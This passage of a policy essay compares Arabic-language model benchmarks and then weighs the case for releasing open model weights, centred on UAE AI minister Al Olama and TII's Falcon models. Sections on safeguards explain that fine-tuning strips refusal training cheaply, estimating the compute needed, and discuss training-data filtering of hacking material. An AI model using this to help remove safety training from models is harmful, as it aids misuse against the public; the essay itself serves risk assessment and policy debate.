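| QIMMA | TII | Average over 14 sets of questions | Jais 2 70B: 65.8% | Qwen3.5 397B: about 68% |
| Dialogues in 13 dialects | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | Share of correct choices among three replies | Hala 9B: 73.3%; Jais 2 8B: 71.0% | GPT-5: 94.8% |
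| Alyah | TII | Share of correct answers on Emirati dialect and culture | Falcon-Emirati 7B: 84.83% | Open models tested: lower |

TII claimed that Falcon-H1 Arabic outperformed models more than twice its size. The two it named, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, were both more than a year old by then. TII also ran Falcon's tests itself. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*, a Hugging Face post by TII's developers, acknowledges that they used different software from the leaderboard's and puts the typical difference in scores at less than one point. That difference is too small to matter much, but the choice of models for comparison matters more because stronger open models existed.

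In *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) ranked Qwen3 235B first among open-weight models and reported that open models trained specifically for Arabic did worse than general ones. They suggested that the Arabic models' age might explain this, since the newest family they tested dated from October 2024. The ranking predates Falcon-H1 Arabic, so it does not show how that model compares. It also has a conflict of interest, because the company that owns the model ranked first overall helped produce the ranking. In June 2026 the team corrected an error that had left out passages some questions referred to, which changed some scores slightly.

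The test questions can be faulty. For the QIMMA ranking, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade every question in existing Arabic tests on ten criteria, and sent doubtful ones to native speakers. Their paper, *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports wrong or missing answer keys, unreadable text, and questions that treated stereotypes about a country as facts. They discarded 436 questions, or 3%, from ArabicMMLU, a collection of school and professional exam questions that both older rankings use. In some subjects they discarded more than 80%.

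TII deserves credit for this work, which casts doubt on a test that had helped rank its own model first. The main results include no Falcon model. Jais 2 70B came first on questions about Arab culture, with 82%, but scored only 32% on programming, half the score of a much smaller Qwen model. Training for Arabic seems to help most on questions that require local knowledge. AlQadi and colleagues used two Chinese open-weight models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, as graders, so even TII's quality control depends on models released abroad.

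The dialogue test gives the clearest comparison with closed American models. Al Kautsar and colleagues showed each model a conversation and three possible replies, only one of which fitted the local culture. Guessing would score 33%. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 94.8% in dialect, more than 20 points above the best Arabic-focused model. The comparison is unequal because the researchers limited the open models to between 7 and 9 billion parameters. An OpenAI model also wrote the first drafts of the conversations, which may have helped GPT-5 even though native speakers revised them. Still, a gap this large is strong evidence that a large general model can understand Arabic dialects well without a Gulf government building it.

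The result is different among small models. Hala, an Arabic-focused model with 9 billion parameters, scored 12 points higher than Google's Gemma 2, the best general model of similar size. Several other Arabic models did little better than guessing, so a focus on Arabic doesn't guarantee a good score, but good training in the language clearly helps. This supports a narrower version of the language claim. A hospital or ministry probably needs an Arabic model if it has to keep records on its own machines and can afford only a small model, but it may not need one if it can send its text to an American company.

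The case for giving Emirati Arabic special attention is particularly good. Emarat Al Youm's *من الإمارات.. أول معيار لاختبار فهم الذكاء الاصطناعي لـ 13 لهجة عربية* (2026) reported that the Emirati conversations were among the hardest in the study. In the detailed results, Hala and Gemma 2 both did worse on the UAE than on any of the other 12 countries when Al Kautsar and colleagues asked them in standard Arabic about customs specific to one country.

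Falcon-Emirati addresses that gap, but its test score of 84.83% is hard to interpret. *Alyah* presents the test as the work of TII, which also trained the model. Al Bayan reported that the questions cover everyday usage, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry, and that Falcon-Emirati beat all the open Arabic and multilingual models in the comparison. That result shows that training on one dialect can lift a small model above other open ones. The comparison left out closed models such as GPT-5, so it does not show that Emiratis would get better answers from Falcon-Emirati than from the best general system.

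Writing in a dialect is harder, and no model does it reliably yet. Emarat Al Youm reported that models can describe an Emirati wedding accurately, including the right congratulations, but fail when asked to phrase them as Emiratis would. Al Kautsar and colleagues asked models to continue conversations in a named dialect and used software to identify the dialect of the replies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the right dialect 51% of the time, GPT-5 45% and Jais 2 8B 21%. These figures are too low, because the software's categories do not match national dialects and it marked even clear Gulf Arabic as wrong. Having native speakers compare Falcon-Emirati's writing with GPT-5's would test the case for a national model much better than another score on Alyah.

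## The dispute over releasing model weights

Anyone who downloads a model can adapt it without asking the developer, even for fraud, hacking or more serious harm. Some researchers and officials therefore argue that developers should keep the weights of their most capable models private. Al Olama has argued for open models and warned about the misuse of AI, but he has not linked open models to misuse in any reported remarks.

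### The case for release

Yann LeCun argued for openness on the September 2024 World Economic Forum panel with Al Olama. He expected AI to become "the repository of all human knowledge" and said he could not see how a single organisation, "particularly on the west coast of the US", could train systems to suit the whole world. He said people need a wide choice of AI assistants for the same reason they need a wide choice of newspapers. He wanted communities to fine-tune shared models on their own material, and imagined something like Wikipedia where anyone could help train the models.

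The part of this argument about language has weakened since then, because GPT-5's results in Arabic dialects suggest that one American company can serve many languages well. The part about values and control has held up better, because a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model through its own service still decides which changes to allow and can withdraw the service.

Releasing weights also lets outside researchers repeat the developer's tests, examine the model's internal workings and study the same version years later, whereas a company can alter a hosted model at any time. According to a 2024 report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, open weights also bring less wealthy groups into AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers, and let people use a model without sharing their data with another company. Even *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight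 LLMs* (2025), a paper about the dangers, accepts that open weights have driven innovation, transparency and competition.

LeCun has since left Meta. Smith (2025) reported that he was raising money for AMI Labs, a new company that aims to build AI that understands the physical world. LeCun still campaigns for openness, and *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes a transcript of his keynote at UN Open Source Week. In Belshaw's summary, LeCun thinks fears about AI are being exaggerated, probably to bring about regulation that would destroy open-source alternatives. Some companies would certainly gain from such rules, but the fears could still be justified.

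Meta has been less consistent. On the 2024 panel, LeCun said that it made all its foundational AI open. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta would keep some of its largest new models proprietary, and that Alibaba had done the same with its most powerful Qwen models. Meta moved back towards openness in August, when it released the model Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In an essay that Fortune (2026) quoted, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed restrictions on foreign open models and said American ones should be the best in the world. These reversals support the view Al Olama expressed in his remarks on DeepSeek, that one open release does little to show whether the next will be open.

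### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own machines can watch for abuse, block users and fix faults. It loses these controls when it releases the weights. According to *The Open-Weight Dilemma*, a talk abstract from the open-source developer conference FOSDEM, central control "vanishes the moment weights are published". The company can take down the download page but cannot delete the copies people already have.

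Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, and further training can undo the refusals. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, argues that users can remove these safeguards "with minimal effort".

The arithmetic supports this. If retraining the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 took a million tokens of examples, it would require about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. One of the Nvidia A100 chips that TII used for Falcon 180B could do that in about 22 minutes at half its top speed. Al Olama's plan to customise Falcon for other governments depends on fine-tuning needing so little computing, so he cannot easily dismiss the objection.

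The harm from releasing a model's weights depends on what the model can do. Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* (2024) mentioned election interference and sexual images made without the subject's consent, neither of which requires the most advanced models. The most serious concerns involve attacks that now require rare expertise. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the International AI Safety Report, a UK-led review of the evidence, warned that future open-weight releases would probably help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. The FOSDEM abstract reports that publicly available models already score above 90% on tests of cyberattack knowledge, but answering questions is easier than breaking into a defended network.

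### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because an attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the model. However, it also makes the model less useful to legitimate users, such as people who defend computer networks and need to understand attacks.

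The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that removing cyberattack material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

Filtering therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. One likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep improving. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, where more of the danger lies in specialist knowledge that most users never need. Even then, it cannot stop someone from including the missing documents with a question.

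Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the first release. A delay like this lets a developer watch for misuse while it can still change or withdraw the model, although 12 days is a short time to find rare but serious abuse.

### Judging a release by the risk it adds

Some researchers and officials take a position between full openness and a ban on releasing powerful models, and consider how much risk a particular release would add. They compare what a person could do with the new model to what that person could already do using search engines, textbooks, closed AI services and downloadable models. NTIA used this comparison in its 2024 report and recommended that the US government monitor open models rather than restrict them at that stage.

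The test is strictest for the developer with the most capable model. A model much better at hacking than any other downloadable model could give attackers new abilities, while one that only matches five others adds little risk. The test's main weakness is that small increases in risk accumulate. Each developer can compare its model with the one released just before it, and no one is responsible for the total. A release can also turn out to be more dangerous than it appeared in the first tests, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its weights are released.

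*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, with different levels of openness and a rigorous risk assessment for each model. Developers would open a model only if they had credible evidence that its risks "can be effectively mitigated". If a developer wanted to release a dangerous model and another developer's equivalent was already available, the added-risk test would probably allow the release. The stricter standard would not, because neither developer had shown that it could control the danger.

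How much difference a leading open model makes depends on how far it trails the closed ones. The best open-weight models are some months behind. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on 3 December, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. With a gap of months, keeping weights private delays the spread of a dangerous ability but does not prevent it, unless every developer that could match the model also holds back. The delay is still useful if software companies and health authorities use it to prepare defences.

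### Al Olama's fears and his view of regulation

Al Olama shares some of the fears of people who oppose releasing model weights. In 2024 he told Gunia that deepfakes would cause a "fundamental truth crisis" and possibly a political one. He also worried that AI could make it easier to create biological weapons, and said there were "very few guardrails" to prevent these outcomes. He wanted a global coalition to regulate AI, but he did not mention model weights.

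Al Olama's closest remark on openness and risk was a warning about closed-source technology. In June 2024, after Apple announced a partnership with OpenAI, CNN's Becky Anderson asked him about Elon Musk's threat to ban Apple devices from his companies. According to The BrandBerries' *UAE Minister For AI Reacts To Apple's Announcement Of New AI Partnership*, he called OpenAI's technology a "black box" and said that "anything that is closed source poses risks". He cited Falcon as part of the UAE's focus on openness, and added that the government preferred open source but also needed "the best-in-class technology", which might come from OpenAI.

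This concern is reasonable for a customer who has to trust a supplier with secrets, but it differs from the risk that a stranger will use a downloaded model to hurt someone. Openness reduces the customer's risk and may make it easier for the stranger to do harm, so Al Olama's answer to Anderson does not address the fears he described to Gunia.

His office came closer to discussing the two together in the UAE government's *Towards a Future of Responsible AI* (2025). This white paper records a round table that Al Olama attended with LeCun, Al Bannai and others at the World Governments Summit. It recommends that "we should open-source AI wherever and whenever possible", and a separate passage warns that malicious users move faster than legitimate ones. The participants thought heavy regulation would make this worse, because developers would move to countries with weak rules and criminals would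 ignore the law. The passage does not discuss whether open weights help malicious users. Al Olama wrote only the foreword, which lists open-sourcing among the subjects discussed, so the recommendation is not necessarily his.

Participants also compared AI to Linux, the open-source operating system behind Android phones and much of the internet. They said openness had made Linux safe without strict regulation. The comparison works for reliability, since many programmers can find and fix faults in code they can read, but it works less well for deliberate misuse. CFG points out that outside review generally makes ordinary open-source software more secure, whereas releasing a model lets users remove its protections. People also cannot find a model's flaws by reading its weights the way programmers read code.

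Al Olama prefers to regulate how people use AI. "You can't govern AI. It is impossible," he told an audience in Dubai in October 2023, according to The National (2023). He said a self-driving car needs different rules from a language model. In the Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*, he proposed that governments regulate "the use cases" instead.

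Regulating use suits open models when the user is a bank or a hospital, because a regulator can inspect and punish it whichever model it runs. It is much weaker against someone working in private on a biological weapon. The authorities would have to find that person before the attack, and the developer could not help because it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Rules on use are therefore weakest against the threat Al Olama fears most, which gives him a reason to support checks before release as well.

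Al Olama has often warned against too much regulation. In November 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that the Middle East had "overregulated" the printing press and banned it for 200 years. In April 2024 he told the Atlantic Council that most governments that banned technologies they did not understand had later backtracked. In a speech in April 2025 he described himself as "pro-regulation in ways that are necessary", but said he wanted the UAE to be a centre for developing AI rather than for regulating it (Abbas, 2025, *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry*). In the same speech he gave the British car industry of the 1800s as an example of over-regulation.

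These examples are better arguments against banning AI than against withholding weights. The Ottoman ban kept printed books from readers, but people can still use a closed model through its developer's service. They can't change the model, though, or keep it if the developer cuts them off. That is a real loss for the countries Al Olama wants to help, but a much smaller one than losing the technology altogether.

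He has also called for early regulation. His "biggest fear" in October 2023 was that governments would take too long, and a year later he again stressed the need for proactive rules, according to The National (2024). At Davos in January 2024, he argued that countries could not regulate AI separately (GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*). That is especially true of open weights, because weights released legally in one country can be downloaded almost everywhere.

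In July 2026, Al Olama called for stronger international institutions and independent judicial bodies to oversee AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* reported his warning that AI could become "tyrannical" by reinforcing existing concentrations of power. Open models are one possible remedy for this, so his concern is a reason to release weights.

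Al Olama sounded less worried in October, when he told CNBC that people greatly exaggerated what AI systems can do and that the UAE would not ask companies to stop, Al Bayan reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results, published about two weeks later, are evidence against his claim of exaggeration, at least in cybersecurity, where the downloadable model more than doubled its predecessor's score even after filtering. Within a week of the CNBC report, *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms* (Christou, 2026) reported Al Olama's call for the major powers to agree on rules for AI in destructive systems.

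In the CNBC interview, Al Olama also objected to AI companies calling themselves "labs", which he thought made profit-seeking businesses sound like charities. He said governments should hold them accountable. That is harder with open weights, because a developer that has released them can truthfully say it had no way of knowing about abuse, whereas a company that hosts its model can answer for abuse it failed to stop. Accountability would then have to cover what the developer did before the release, including how it tested the model and what it left out of the training data. The same standard would apply to TII, even though it is a government laboratory, not a company.

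Al Olama largely agrees with LeCun about the benefits of openness, and on the September 2024 panel he criticised "fearmongers" who talk about AI taking over the world. He takes misuse more seriously than LeCun appears to. But he has not said whether some models are too dangerous to release, or what evidence would persuade him that they are.

### What this means for Falcon

TII's recent general models are among the easier ones to justify releasing under the added-risk test. The largest Falcon-H1 has 34 billion parameters, while Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 has 397 billion. Someone looking for help with a cyberattack would have little reason to choose Falcon over Kimi K3.1 Pro. A criminal may prefer a small model because it can run cheaply on a private machine, but other companies offer small models too.

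The answer was less obvious in September 2023, when Falcon 180B ranked first among pretrained open models. TII then had more to prove than any other developer, and would again if it released the larger model that Al Bannai described in 2024.

Falcon-Emirati could also be an exception to open release. If it writes the Emirati dialect as well as it understands it, it could help fraudsters sound local or propagandists write convincing messages, a risk close to the truth crisis Al Olama fears. Offering it only through Falcon Chat would let TII watch for such misuse, but users would lose some of the freedom that Al Olama values in open models.

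TII has published little evidence about misuse. Its technical paper on the 2023 models left alignment to later work. The results it has promoted since then mainly measure general ability, mathematics and Arabic. They do not measure whether a model gives useful help with weapons or hacking, or how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals. The OSAI Index assesses openness and has no category for safety testing. Hacid argued in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power* that transparency often strengthens safety. TII could support his claim directly by publishing misuse tests, which it could run on small models at modest cost.

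TII's use policy is a weak substitute for testing. It bans illegal uses and harmful falsehoods, so it covers most of what Al Olama fears. If a known company broke the rules, TII could threaten to revoke the company's right to use the model, or sue. An anonymous user running the model on a private computer has little to fear from either, and TII would probably never learn of the breach. The policy does not apply to Falcon 40B, which TII released under Apache 2.0. TII has much more power over its own hosted services, where it can block accounts.

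The UAE government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) presents the open release of Falcon as a contribution to the global AI community. Elsewhere, it calls for "checkpoints within AI tools" so that governments can enforce ethical standards. Someone who holds the weights could remove such a checkpoint, just as they could remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The policy does not resolve this problem, and its section on safety does not mention open weights.

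The European Union's AI Act sets firmer requirements, and it applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, even for free. Developers of general-purpose models must normally document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. The Act waives both documentation duties for free and open-source models whose weights and design are public, but their developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The waiver does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce serious dangers, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

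The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, or 38% of that. A model the size of the largest Falcon-H1 would reach the threshold only after training on about 49 trillion tokens, 3.5 times the 14 trillion that TII reported for Falcon 3. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it is unlikely to do so for Falcon.

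TII may have more trouble with its licences than with its models' abilities. The waiver requires a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. Apache 2.0 qualifies, but the restrictions in TII's own licences make it doubtful that its later models do. If they do not, TII must provide the full documentation. It must provide the training-data summary in either case, and the OSAI Index found Falcon's disclosure of training data weak. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).
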